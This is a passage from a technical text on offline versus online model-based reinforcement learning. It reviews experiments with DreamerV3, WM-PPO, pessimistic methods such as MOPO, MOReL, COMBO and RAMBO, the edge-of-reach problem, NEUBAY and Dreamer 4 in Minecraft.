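There was reason to hope that a world model would do better, because the layout of a room doesn't depend on who drives through it. One agent's recordings should therefore teach a model that another agent can use. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with DreamerV3 on 31 simulated tasks. Eighteen are from the DeepMind Control Suite, which provided nine movement tasks, each in a version with camera images and a version with direct state readings. Eight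 are robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, and five are small video games from MinAtar. Each run lasted one million environment steps, and most results average three random seeds.

| Agent | Training data | Order | Do its own actions enter the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | its own growing buffer | as it learns | yes |
| Passive | the Active agent's complete buffer | random, all available from the start | no |
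| Tandem | the Active agent's training batches | same as the Active agent | no |

The Tandem agent differs from the Active agent only in its initial weights and the policy that develops from them, so the content and order of the data can't explain a performance gap between the two. The Passive agent is the ordinary offline learner. It also differs from the Active agent in having all the data from the start, including successful episodes from late in the Active agent's training. Comparing the Passive and Tandem agents shows the effect of this early access.

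Both offline agents generally scored lower than the Active agent, with the Tandem agent furthest behind. Their world models also made larger errors on episodes their own policies produced. Early access to the data helped the Passive agent in some tasks. It learned faster at first in a task where it used images to make a four-legged robot run, and in the game Space Invaders it did not fall behind the Active agent. In other tasks its scores fell again late in training, as its model overfitted the fixed data.

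Lucky initial weights don't explain the Active agent's lead, because Passive agents that started with the same weights as the Active agent did no better than those that started with different ones. For Tandem agents, mixing even a small share of different weights into the Active agent's initial weights eventually led to a large difference in scores, although Chen and colleagues tested this with only one seed. A slightly different start leads to a different policy, so the data correct the Active agent's mistakes instead of the Tandem agent's.

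### Losing the way in a maze

The simplest task shows how this happens. A point has to move from the top left of a maze to a goal at the bottom right, and only the Active agent learned to get there. Chen and colleagues took one final path from each agent and counted how often each cell on it appeared in the training data. The median was 650 visits for the Active agent, 54.5 for the Passive agent and 37 for the Tandem agent.

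Part of this difference arises because the data come from the Active agent's own trips, which were bound to cover its final route well. A median of 54.5 visits also means that the data include many visits to a typical cell, although they may hardly cover a few cells.

The step-by-step records show that both offline agents set off in a poor direction while still in familiar cells, where their models predicted well, so their policies had gone wrong before the agents reached any unfamiliar cells. In those cells, the models failed too. At one point the Passive agent's model reconstructed an image with the point near the goal, when it was far away in a region new to the model. DreamerV3's actor receives only the model's summary of the world, so an error like this also corrupts the next action. The agents sometimes drifted back into familiar cells, but their policies soon led them out again.

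Chen and colleagues attribute the bad policies to model exploitation. Each offline policy learned routes that looked good only in its model, and without self-correction it continued to train on them.

The critics' estimates support this explanation. In seven tasks, Chen and colleagues compared the predicted value of the starting state with the return the agent earned. The offline agents tended to predict high values even when they earned little, and their errors were larger than the Active agent's. The measure is rough, though, as even the Active agent's error was larger than the true return in a robot-arm pick-and-place task.

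### The same model with a different policy

Chen and colleagues tested whether the offline agents did worse only because they had worse world models by giving them the Active agent's model. In one control, the Tandem agent received a copy of that model at every training step and trained only its own actor and critic. In the other, the Passive agent received the final model, frozen, and trained a new policy in it from scratch.

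Both agents still often did worse than the Active agent. With the continually copied model, the agent did almost as well as the Active agent on a hopping robot with state readings, but much worse on the four-legged robot. The frozen model gave no comparable benefit, even though it came from the end of the Active agent's training.

A model that works well for one policy can therefore fail for another, as we would expect from Ross and Bagnell's coverage number for the learned policy. During practice, a new policy can leave the Active agent's routes and encounter model errors that the Active agent never needed to correct.

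The controls rule out the explanation that fixed data merely produce a worse model. Model errors could still contribute, because the Active agent's model was imperfect too and the new policies may have exploited its remaining errors. Some of the damage probably comes from learning values from another agent's actions. Ostrovski's passive agents failed at this without any world model, and DreamerV3's critic trains partly on such data. Training the offline policies in a perfect simulator would separate these causes.

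In the copied-model control, the model kept improving as the Active agent made and corrected mistakes, and some of those corrections evidently helped a policy that had not made the mistakes itself. In the frozen-model control, any error that the new policy found stayed in the model for the rest of training. Chen and colleagues suggest testing this explanation by stopping the corrections halfway through a run, but leave that experiment to future work.

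### Expert recordings and exploratory ones

Many robot datasets consist of demonstrations by skilled operators. To mimic this, Chen and colleagues split the Active agent's buffer at 500,000 steps and treated the second half, which contains mostly successful episodes, as expert data. Passive agents trained on this half did worse than ordinary Passive agents, and their models' errors on their own test episodes grew during training. Agents trained on a sample of the same size from the whole buffer did better, because the sample also contained early failures.

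Successful episodes are still useful, since agents trained on the first half alone generally did worse than those trained on the mixed sample. The maze with images was an exception, because the Active agent had solved the task there before the halfway point. The second half mostly repeated one route, so mixing it in made the data less varied.

The "experts" here were late versions of the same learning agent, so the result may not carry over exactly to human demonstrations. But the mechanism would be the same as in the example of the charger robot and the unrecorded rug.

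Collecting exploratory data fills such gaps deliberately. Chen and colleagues used Plan2Explore, which trains several predictors and rewards the agent for reaching states where their predictions differ. One policy collected data by pursuing this reward while a second practised the task in the same world model. With these data, Passive agents generally outperformed the Active agents that had collected them, and Tandem agents came close to the Active agents in most tasks.

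That comparison somewhat favors the offline agents. The Active agent's task policy no longer collected data, so it had lost most of its advantage and could benefit only from corrections to the shared model that came from the exploring policy's data. A fairer comparison is with an Active agent that learns the task in the usual way, which the Passive agents matched only in some tasks. In running with the four-legged robot and in picking and placing, agents trained on purely exploratory data, most of which was unrelated to the task, did much worse than agents trained on task data.

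A mixed reward keeps the exploration closer to what the agent needs:

reward = w_task × task reward + w_expl × disagreement, with w_task + w_expl = 1

At equal weights, a state with a task reward of 0.2 and a disagreement of 0.8 counts for 0.5, as much as one with 0.5 of each. Chen and colleagues compared different weights on three tasks and found that the best w_expl was 0.5 for the four-legged robot, but 0.9 for the maze and for picking and placing. Equal weights improved the four-legged robot's score over task rewards alone, especially for Passive agents. Finding the best weight for a task takes real tests. The data collector also has to carry out the exploration, so this remedy moves the risky trials to the collector instead of removing them.

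### How much new data an offline agent needs

The other remedy is to give the Passive agent some real trials of its own. After every 20,000 steps of training, it collected 2,000 steps and added them to its buffer. Over a full run this added 100,000 steps, or 10% of the original data, which was enough to restore the agent to roughly the Active agent's performance.

A tenth of that amount, 1%, was not enough. The agent received 2,000 new steps only five times during the run. Its scores fluctuated strongly in several tasks and sometimes fell below those of a Passive agent with no new data. Chen and colleagues suggest that each small batch helped briefly before the model overfitted the old data again, and that a few unusual episodes may also have disrupted training.

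They then tried collecting data only when needed. Every 5,000 steps, the agent ran four real evaluation episodes. If the model's loss on these episodes was more than 1.35 times its loss on episodes from the buffer, the agent collected another 2,000 steps. Across the 31 tasks, this added between nothing and 20.31% to the buffer. The average was 5.67%, which means about 28 of the 200 checks in a run led to new data. Performance was similar to that of the fixed 10% schedule.

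The 5.67% figure counts only the steps added to the buffer, not the evaluation episodes. Chen and colleagues' appendix shows full episodes for two tasks, the maze and a running cheetah, both with images. Each episode lasts 500 steps, so four evaluation episodes per check take 2,000 steps, and the 200 checks in a run take 400,000.

| Schedule | Steps added | Steps spent on checks | Total real steps |
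|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 10% | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Adaptive, maze | 46,200 | 400,000 | 446,200 |
| Adaptive, cheetah | 65,300 | 400,000 | 465,300 |

The adaptive schedule thus needs less data in the buffer but uses more than four times as many real steps as the fixed schedule. In MinAtar, where an episode can last up to 2,500 steps, the checks could take even more steps. The evaluation episodes come from the current policy, so their data could correct the model, but the schedule doesn't add them to the buffer.

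Chen and colleagues acknowledge the need for evaluation episodes and propose less frequent checks. With one check every 50,000 steps, the 20 checks would use 40,000 steps. But they could trigger at most 40,000 steps of new data, or 4%, unless each collection became larger. For a real robot, the fixed schedule looks better, at least until someone finds a trigger that works without real trials.

The trigger can also miss failures. In Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, one group of offline agents did badly although their models' loss stayed low. A collision sends the player back to the familiar start, so the average includes few steps with large errors. The adaptive schedule added no data in this game. A robot's errors could go uncorrected for the same reason if its failures end the episode at once.

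Both schedules also start from a million steps that an online agent had already collected. They show how few new trials it takes to repair an offline agent when good recordings exist, but an engineer starting without any would not save 90% of the trials.

### Models that learn well and models that explore well

Chen and colleagues kept the learning method the same and changed who collected the data. An earlier paper, *Models, Pixels, and Rewards* (Babaeizadeh, Saffar and colleagues, 2020), instead varied the world model, comparing five designs on seven control tasks with camera images. The agents had no learned policy and chose their actions by decision-time planning. In the online test, each design learned from data it had helped collect. In the offline test, all five learned from the combined data from all the online runs.

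The order of the designs changed between the tests. These are the scores for a walking robot, out of a possible 1,000:

| What the model predicts | Online | Offline |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 156 | 300 |
| Next image from images, reward from the predicted image | 373 | 568 |
| Next image from images, reward from internal code | 251 | 731 |
| Next internal code, reward from that code | 645 | 552 |
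| Next internal code, reward from the predicted image | 541 | 383 |

The third design ranked fourth of five when trained online but first when trained offline. It could evidently learn to control the walker from good data but did not collect such data itself.

Comparisons across a row are less reliable. The offline pool held 1.25 million samples, against 250,000 for each online run. The offline scores are the 90th percentile of 100 test episodes, while the online scores are averages. Both differences favor the offline column, which probably explains why 32 of the 35 combinations of design and task scored higher offline. These higher scores aren't evidence against Chen and colleagues' finding, since their offline agents had no extra data.

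Babaeizadeh and colleagues speculate that some model error can help an online agent explore. This would fit Sutton's maze experiments, where optimistic errors led the agents to data that corrected those errors. But there is little direct evidence for it. When Babaeizadeh and colleagues trained the models on low-reward states and tested them on high-reward ones, the two best designs for the cheetah were pessimistic. One of the more optimistic designs extrapolated well but controlled the cheetah poorly.

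They also let the planner use the real simulator as a perfect model. On a reaching task with rare rewards, this planner scored only 85, while the five learned models averaged between 480 and 801 online. The planner looked only a short way ahead, so even perfect predictions would often have included no reward. Errors in the learned models may have helped by making some directions look promising, but this is a guess. Whatever the cause, the model that fits a fixed dataset best does not necessarily collect the best data for the next round.

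### A frozen model with a learning policy

In Chen and colleagues' frozen-model control, the agent received neither a better model nor new data. A more recent experiment separates these factors by letting the policy keep learning from real trials while the model stays fixed. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to act in text-based environments. One of these is ScienceWorld, which has elementary science tasks such as finding a living thing and putting it in a box.

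WM-PPO has the policy propose four actions at each step. A world model predicts the text that would follow each distinct action, and a critic estimates the chance of success from there. Training then makes the policy more likely to choose the action with the best estimate. The world model looks only one step ahead and every complete episode is real, so its errors can't accumulate over a long imagined rollout.

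Two versions started with the same world model. One kept retraining it on the agent's new episodes, and the other never changed it. The table gives the share of next observations that each model predicted exactly and the share of preferences that were correct. The second share covers only pairs of actions that led to different real outcomes and for which the method predicted the clearest difference.

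| Training rounds | Exact predictions, updated | Exact predictions, fixed | Correct preferences, updated | Correct preferences, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13–24 | 84% | 81% | 72% | 67% |
| 25–36 | 86% | 80% | 79% | 75% |
| 37–48 | 86% | 74% | 88% | 53% |
| 49–60 | 85% | 68% | 93% | 64% |

The fixed model's share of exact predictions fell from 81% to 68% because the policy moved on to other states and actions. Its preferences were nearly as reliable as the updated model's in the first two phases, but little better than chance in the third. A test of the model's accuracy at the start of training would not have revealed this later decline.

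Each model was tested only on the states that its own policy visited, so the two columns of predictions cover different states. The policy with the fixed model may have reached states that are harder for any model to predict. Scoring both models on the same states would show how much of the gap in accuracy comes from not updating the fixed model. The agent, though, needs accurate predictions for the states it visits.

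At the end of training, the version with the updated model succeeded in 47.2% of ScienceWorld's test tasks, averaged over three runs. The version with the fixed model reached 38.7% in its only run. Another control, with the same pattern of real episodes but no guidance from a world model, reached 40.8%. In ALFWorld, a simpler household environment, the corresponding figures were 88.4%, 76.3% and 78.5%, so in both environments using the fixed model, by then outdated, gave about the same results as using none.

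The fixed model could have done more harm without WM-PPO's check, which compares the model's preferences with the outcomes of real episodes and gives them less weight when they prove unreliable. In the run with the fixed model, this check repeatedly switched off even the preferences with the clearest predicted difference. An offline learner can't make such a check because it has no new outcomes.

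### Few seeds and missing safeguards

All of these results come from simulators or text environments, where a failed trial does no damage and the next one can begin at once. The experiments also used few runs. If a method failed completely in one run out of five, an experiment with three seeds would miss the failure about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Chen and colleagues got a chance result that contradicted their explanation, when a single saved agent for picking and placing had accurate value estimates but a poor score. The mismatch disappeared when they repeated the task with three seeds.

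A Passive agent trains on an online learner's whole history, including its early failures and later successes. A company's archive is more likely to resemble the expert half of the buffer, on which offline agents did worse. An offline agent trained on such an archive may therefore trail an online learner by more than the Passive agent trailed the Active one.

The measured gap between offline and online learners may be larger than it would be with a well-designed offline method. Chen and colleagues ran DreamerV3, an online method, on fixed data without an uncertainty penalty or any other precaution against unfamiliar states. Their policies could follow a false route through the maze as long as the model predicted reward for it. None of these experiments included a dedicated offline method, so they don't show how much of the gap would remain with one.

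## Agents that learn only from recorded data

Chen and colleagues' offline agents followed false routes because nothing in their training discouraged it. Dedicated offline methods make doubtful predictions less attractive to the agent during practice. Because these methods can't test a prediction in the real environment, they need some other sign that it may be wrong, and they protect the agent only as far as that sign is reliable.

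Researchers call such methods *pessimistic* or *conservative* because they train the policy on estimates that are worse than the model's best guess wherever the recorded data leave that guess uncertain. Four standard examples are MOPO, MOReL, COMBO and RAMBO, published between 2020 and 2022.

### MOPO: a deduction from imagined reward

MBPO can run offline if it trains its model once, on the recordings, and never updates it. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, found that this already worked surprisingly well. They then changed the reward of every imagined step from r to

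r − λu

where u estimates how wrong the model's prediction is for that state and action, and λ converts the error into reward.

The choice of λ follows the simulation lemma, in which a step into a wrong state can lose at most the whole remaining return. If u measures the model's error in total variation distance and rewards lie between 0 and R_max, then λ = γR_max/(1 − γ), or 9 for γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1. The lemma applies the model's largest error to every policy, whereas MOPO penalizes each policy only for errors along its own imagined rollouts. If u is never smaller than the true error, a policy's real return is at least as high as its penalized return in the model.

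Suppose the charger robot can drive around the rug in ten steps or across it in six, with the third and fourth of those six steps on the rug. The reward is 1 at the charger. On bare floor u is 0.001, so each step there carries a penalty of 0.009.

| Route | u on the rug | Return in the model | After deductions | Real return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around the rug | – | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Across the rug | 0.05 | 0.59 | −0.13 | 0 |
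| Across the rug | 0.001 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0 |

With u = 0.05 the policy avoids the rug, even though the true error there is close to 1, because any estimate above about 0.017 is enough. In the last row, u is the same on the rug as on bare floor, and the robot gets stuck. If the rug were easy to cross, setting u too high would be a milder mistake, but it would keep the robot on the long route permanently.

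Yu and colleagues assume in their proof that u never falls below the true error, but in practice they estimate u with a heuristic. They train several networks, each of which predicts the next state and how much it is likely to vary, and set u to the largest predicted variation. This estimate can be too high or too low. On a wet floor the robot slips unpredictably, so a network that has learned this correctly still predicts large variation and triggers a deduction. On the rug, which was not in the training data, all the networks may predict little variation, making u too small.

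MOPO's penalty is still in use. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines it with PPO, a common policy-learning algorithm, to train controllers for real robots. The penalty there depends on *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge and which more data could reduce.

### MOReL: an end to the rollout

*MOReL* (Kidambi et al., 2020) divides state-action pairs into known and unknown. A pair is known if the total variation distance between the model's predicted distribution over next states and the true one is guaranteed to be at most α. When an imagined rollout reaches an unknown pair, it moves permanently to an extra state called HALT, which gives a reward of −κ at every step. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, κ = 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, HALT has a value of −10, the lowest possible.

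This changes which policies the data have to cover. In Ross and Bagnell's batch guarantee, the possible loss grew with the coverage numbers of both the learned policy and the comparison policy. Kidambi and colleagues' guarantee has no term for where the learned policy goes, since entering unknown territory only lowers its score. Apart from imperfect planning and errors in the known region, the learned policy falls short of the best one by at most

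2R_max/(1 − γ) × E[γᵀ]

where E stands for the average and T is the number of steps before the best policy first does something unknown. With the same numbers as above, the limit is 16.2 out of a possible 20 for T = 2 and 0.85 for T = 30. Pessimism thus achieves offline much of what the interactive method achieved with new data, provided that the detector of unknown combinations works.

Measuring the true total variation would require the real environment. *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the practical substitute, in which several networks predict the next state and a combination of state and action counts as unknown if any two predictions differ by more than a threshold. The policy can exploit a false prediction if the networks agree on it, because the rollout continues. Kidambi and colleagues acknowledge that the detector can also reject accurate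 predictions. When the networks disagree about something the model gets roughly right, the rollout ends and the policy never learns what lies beyond. MOPO deducts reward instead of ending the rollout, so a policy can cross a short uncertain stretch and return to familiar states, which Yu and colleagues see as a possible advantage.

The reward in the final state also affects whether the policy avoids the unknown. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a construction like MOReL's but sets this reward to 0, which deters the policy only if it could otherwise expect positive rewards. A robot that loses 0.1 per step on a long drive would get a higher total reward in the model by seeking out something unknown, because the losses would then end.

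*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that MOPO and MOReL both originally assumed that the designer supplies the reward function. Their guarantees therefore don't cover mistakes in a reward the model has learned.

### COMBO and RAMBO: no error estimate

Neural networks' uncertainty estimates are often poor, so *COMBO* (2021) does not use them. While training the critic, it lowers the values of state-action pairs from imagined rollouts and raises those of pairs in the recordings. If a pair is equally common in both, the two changes roughly cancel. *COMBO* therefore treats a pair as a possible error when it is more common in the imagined rollouts than in the recordings.

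This sign doesn't directly measure accuracy, so the reduction lowers the value of correct predictions about rarely recorded actions and misses false predictions backed by many recordings, such as the reward for hugging bears in the forest example. The strength of the reduction also needs tuning, and *COMBO* lists choosing such settings offline as an open problem.

*RAMBO-RL* (2022) changes the model itself. Training alternates between improving the policy in the model and altering the model's transitions so that the policy does worse, while the model still has to fit the recordings. Thousands of recorded drives on bare floor keep the altered model from predicting obstacles there. There are no recordings on the rug, so the model can predict that the robot gets stuck on it, and the policy no longer favours the shortcut.

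Here, a prediction is suspect if a worse one would fit the data equally well. An excellent but unrecorded route is therefore treated the same way as the rug. If the recordings are misleading, the model still has to fit them, so the overestimate remains. The search for bad outcomes can also predict something less bad than what would really happen, such as a delay on the rug instead of a complete standstill.

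Later methods have surpassed most of the scores from this period. D4RL, a widely used collection of recorded datasets, scores policies on a scale where 0 matches random actions and 100 matches an expert. On its 12 datasets for simulated running, hopping and walking robots, MOPO averages 70.3, RAMBO 68.9 and COMBO 66.8, while VIPO, a pessimistic method from 2025, averages 83.6.

### How well disagreement tracks error

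*Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that Yu and colleagues tried only one estimate of u, the largest predicted variation. Lu, Ball and colleagues later used other ensemble-based estimates in MOPO, in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021). A common choice is *ensemble disagreement*, the spread between the predictions of several networks trained on the same data from different random starts. The networks should make similar predictions where data are plentiful and different ones where data are missing.

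Models in an ensemble often disagree more when their predictions are less accurate. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, trained an ensemble on recordings of a simulated running robot and compared its disagreement with its actual error during imagined rollouts. The rank correlation was 0.80, where 1 would mean that disagreement and error ranked all the predictions in the same order.

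That is a good result for one dataset, but MOPO's proof requires the estimates to be at least as large as the true errors, not just in the right order. If every estimate were a hundredth of the true error, the rank correlation would be 1 and the guarantee would still fail. The rollouts in this comparison also ran well past the point where a method would normally stop them, so they include many large errors that are easy to recognise.

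Disagreement also can't reveal an error that all the networks share. Networks of the same design, trained on the same drives over bare floor, may all predict that the rug behaves like bare floor. In the forest example, every network would learn the false average of 0.925, and more recordings would bring their predictions closer together.

### Failure with a perfect model

In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested whether model errors are the only problem in offline imagination. They replaced the learned model with a perfect one, the real simulator, and changed nothing else. Penalties for model uncertainty then become zero, so all methods that rely on them become the same procedure. The table compares MOBILE, a leading method of this kind at the time, with RAVL, which Sims and colleagues propose instead.

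| Robot and dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, perfect model | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Walker, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker, medium and expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

The cause is the short rollouts these methods use, an approach taken from MBPO. For example, a robot in a corridor of numbered tiles moves at most one tile per step. The recordings cover tiles 1 to 10, and every imagined rollout starts on one of them and lasts three steps. A rollout from tile 10 can reach tile 13 only on its last step, whatever the policy does. Sims and colleagues call a state like tile 13 an *edge-of-reach* state.

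The critic learns the value of a state from the reward and the estimated value of the next state. Tile 13 appears in the data only as a next state, so training never corrects its value. Suppose the critic estimates 50 for it when the true value is 0. At γ = 0.9, training then moves the estimate for tile 12 towards 45, tile 11 towards 40.5 and tile 10 towards 36.5. The policy starts to favour moves towards tile 13. Because one network estimates all the values, raising those of nearby tiles can also raise the estimate for tile 13, and the estimates can climb without limit.

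An online learner would drive towards tile 13 in a real trial. The tile would then become a starting point for later rollouts, and the critic would learn its value. An agent with a fixed dataset can't do this because its rollouts always start from the same set of recorded states.

Sims and colleagues confirmed the mechanism in a simple two-dimensional world with perfect predictions, where rollouts lasted 10 steps and episodes lasted 30. The policy improved at first, then began to head for places it had never visited, and eventually went to an arbitrary edge-of-reach state regardless of reward. Training succeeded when they inserted the correct values for only the edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states.

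They also checked whether false rewards from a learned model could explain the inflated values. For a walking robot, the value estimates grew beyond 10¹⁰. Rewards of about 4 per step give a discounted total of about 400 at γ = 0.99, so the model would have had to predict rewards of around 10⁸ per step to explain these estimates. Its predicted rewards averaged 3.96, the same as the rewards from the real simulator.

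RAVL fixes the problem by changing the critic. It trains several critics, usually ten, and uses their lowest estimate of the next state's value. The critics disagree most about states none of them has trained on, so those states get low values. Disagreement about value, instead of disagreement about what happens next, now signals a possible error, and this signal remains even when the model is perfect. Like any ensemble, the critics can share a mistake, and the policy would still favor an edge-of-reach state that they all overrate.

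These results weaken the usual explanation for why penalties such as MOPO's work. Sims and colleagues argue that the penalties help mainly by accident, because the model tends to be uncertain far from the recorded data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to be. If so, a more accurate model makes these methods less safe, because the penalty shrinks while the values of edge-of-reach states remain untrained.

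The direct evidence for the accident is modest. MOPO's penalty correlated with the disagreement of RAVL's critics at 0.27 to 0.49 on three datasets, so one accounts for at most about a quarter of the variation in the other. The stronger evidence is that RAVL roughly matches MOBILE's scores with a learned model and no penalty.

Model errors can still matter outside the main benchmarks. Sims and colleagues note that learned models are very accurate on those benchmarks, which makes them a poor test of protection against model errors. When they added RAVL to an offline version of DreamerV2, which learns from images, keeping the penalty for model uncertainty improved the results. The offline DreamerV3 agents in Chen and colleagues' experiments predicted high values but earned little. This could happen if the policy exploited errors in the model or if the critic's values at the end of each 16-step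 rollout were untrained, and the agents may have had both problems.

### The dispute over pessimism

Pessimism also has a drawback, which in the example with three actions was the loss of action C. Ni and colleagues show the same problem with two slot machines and 100 pulls. All recordings come from machine 0, which pays out half the time, so the agent can't learn from them how good machine 1 is. With a large enough penalty, the agent stays with machine 0 forever.

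Their alternative is to train the policy to do well on average across all plausible models, instead of in a pessimistic one. Some models in the ensemble predict that machine 1 is better and others that it is worse. The policy can use what has happened earlier in the episode, so it learns to try machine 1 first and then settle on whichever machine pays more. If machine 1 pays out 90% of the time, an agent that tries it and keeps playing it earns 90 on average, against 50 for the cautious agent. If machine 1 pays out 10% of the time, ten trial pulls earn an average of 4 less than the cautious agent would earn from the same number of pulls.

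The agent makes these trial pulls in the real environment after deployment. Its training is still offline, and the outcomes change its behavior for the rest of the episode but do not correct the world model. In the earlier three-action example, such an agent might also try B and lose 100. Ni and colleagues advise restoring the penalty where safety matters.

The full method, NEUBAY, uses an ensemble of 100 world models and picks one for each imagined rollout. Without a penalty, overestimated values become the main danger, which NEUBAY counters with longer rollouts. At γ = 0.99, the critic's estimate at the end of a rollout is discounted to 95% of its value after 5 steps and to less than 8% after 256. Most of the learning signal in long rollouts therefore comes from predicted rewards, so learning depends more on the model's accuracy and less on the critic.

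NEUBAY can use rollouts of up to several hundred steps, although Janner and colleagues had found 200-step rollouts harmful. This is partly because it stops each rollout when the ensemble's disagreement exceeds the highest level seen in the recorded data. Unlike MOReL, it doesn't penalize the policy for reaching that point, and the critic estimates the remaining return as usual. NEUBAY also limits how far the predicted state can move in one step, which keeps errors from exploding. When Ni and colleagues lowered the stopping threshold to a level that 10% of the recorded steps exceed, the average score on D4RL's 12 locomotion datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5.

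NEUBAY therefore still needs a signal that predictions are unreliable. It uses this signal to decide when to stop imagining, whereas MOPO uses such a signal to lower rewards.

Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets. For Adroit and AntMaze, the table compares NEUBAY with the best other method that uses a world model.

| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
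| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit (handling objects) | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze (navigation) | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY had a lower average on all four benchmarks. It had the best mean score on 7 of the 33 datasets, and 3 of those gains were statistically significant. Its performance depended heavily on the type of data. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of 7 with medium quality and moderate coverage, but only 3 of 15 with medium quality and narrow coverage. An archive of careful, repetitive driving probably belongs in the last group.

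Adding penalties to NEUBAY gave mixed results. A small penalty hardly changed the average on D4RL locomotion, and the largest one reduced it from 80.1 to 57.4. But on one hopper dataset, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. In AntMaze, penalties made the results much worse.

It is also unclear how much the agent benefits from trying options and then settling on one. An agent without memory can't adapt during an episode, but it still scored 75.8 on D4RL locomotion, compared with 80.1 for the full agent, and did slightly better than the full agent on NeoRL. Memory was essential only in AntMaze. For the locomotion tasks, long rollouts seem to matter more than the kind of adaptation shown in the slot machine example.

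The published scores of both optimistic and pessimistic methods also depend on some trials in the real simulator, even if the agents never train on them. Ni and colleagues chose two settings for each dataset by how well the finished policy performed in that simulator. This is common practice in the field, and the methods they compare with were tuned the same way. An engineer who has only recordings can't do this.

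### Dreamer 4: practice close to the recordings

Most of these benchmarks have short state descriptions and simple goals. Dreamer 4, published in September 2025, applied offline imagination to Minecraft, with images as input and ordinary mouse and keyboard actions as output. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions, to find a diamond.

Hafner and colleagues used 2,541 hours of recordings from paid players and held back a tenth of them for testing. Training had three phases:

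1. A transformer with about two billion parameters, counting the part that compresses images, learned to predict the next image from earlier images and actions.
2. The same network learned to imitate the players' actions (*behavioral cloning*) and to predict rewards. The rewards came from events logged in the recordings, such as crafting a pickaxe.
3. The policy practised in imagined rollouts that started from recorded situations. The transformer stayed frozen, and only the small networks for the policy and the values changed.

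Dreamer 4 has no ensemble and no estimate of model error. Its main safeguard during practice is a penalty for departing from the cloned policy. The penalty is 0.3 times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the new policy more often takes actions that the cloned policy rarely takes. If the new policy always takes the same action, the divergence is ln 2 ≈ 0.7 when that action has a probability of 1/2 under the cloned policy, and ln 1000 ≈ 6.9 when it has a probability of 1/1000.

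The penalty thus depends on how rarely players took an action in similar situations, which serves as a sign that the model may be wrong about its outcome. A clever but unusual action is therefore penalized even if the model predicts its outcome correctly, while a common action incurs little penalty even if the model gets its outcome wrong. Hafner and colleagues don't report a version without the penalty, so its effect is unknown.

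Hafner and colleagues made two other choices to address false predictions that arise from expert recordings. Half of the training sequences showed players completing one of the tasks. The researchers excluded this half when training the image predictions in the second phase, because a model trained on successes would predict success too often. They also kept the model from using the current task to predict what happens next, because it could otherwise have learned that players tend to find iron when that is their task. With this restriction, only the agent's actions could influence the predictions.

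To test Dreamer 4's model, a human player tried 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or rowing a boat, and completed 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. The Dreamer 4 model's memory still covers only 9.6 seconds, and inventory items sometimes change for no reason.

Hafner and colleagues then tested the agents in the real game, in 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes, each in a new world. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which each agent obtained an item. Gemma 3 is a general vision-language model, which Hafner and colleagues trained to imitate the same players.

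| Agent | Log | Stone pickaxe | Iron ingot | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning from scratch | 97.3 | 53.8 | 4.3 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Cloning with Gemma 3 | 98.5 | 76.7 | 22.5 | 11.2 | 0.0 |
| Cloning with the world model | 99.6 | 89.4 | 27.8 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
| After imagination | 99.1 | 90.1 | 39.5 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

Practice in imagination raised the success rate for obtaining an iron pickaxe from 16.9% to 29.0% and shortened the average time to get one from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes. It made little difference to the early items, which the cloned policy already obtained almost every time. The success rates for a few early items fell slightly, possibly by chance.

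The diamond result rests on seven successful episodes. The 95% interval for the success rate is about 0.3% to 1.4%, which accounts for chance variation between episodes but not for variation between training runs. Still, the improvement over cloning is unlikely to be due to chance. If both agents were equally likely to find diamonds, the agent trained in imagination would have all seven successes in only 1 of 128 cases.

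For the iron pickaxe, starting from the world model instead of from scratch added 16 percentage points, and imagination then added another 12. Learning to predict the game's images evidently gave the network knowledge that was useful for imitation. Part of the 16-point gain may also come from more data, because the policy cloned from scratch trained only on the sequences that showed completed tasks.

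People also gave the agent its plan, a fixed list of subtasks that it followed during the tests, from mining ten logs to using an iron pickaxe. A cloned policy that started from the world model but received no tasks made an iron pickaxe in 0.1% of episodes. Hafner and colleagues show that offline practice can improve how an agent performs the steps of a long task when humans supply the examples, the rewards and the order of the steps.

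Dreamer 4's result is hard to compare with results from online learning. It found diamonds in 0.7% of episodes, using the full controls. The DreamerV3 agents that Hafner and colleagues trained online in Minecraft all found diamonds, but they had simplified crafting actions and could read the inventory directly, and each needed to succeed only once during training.

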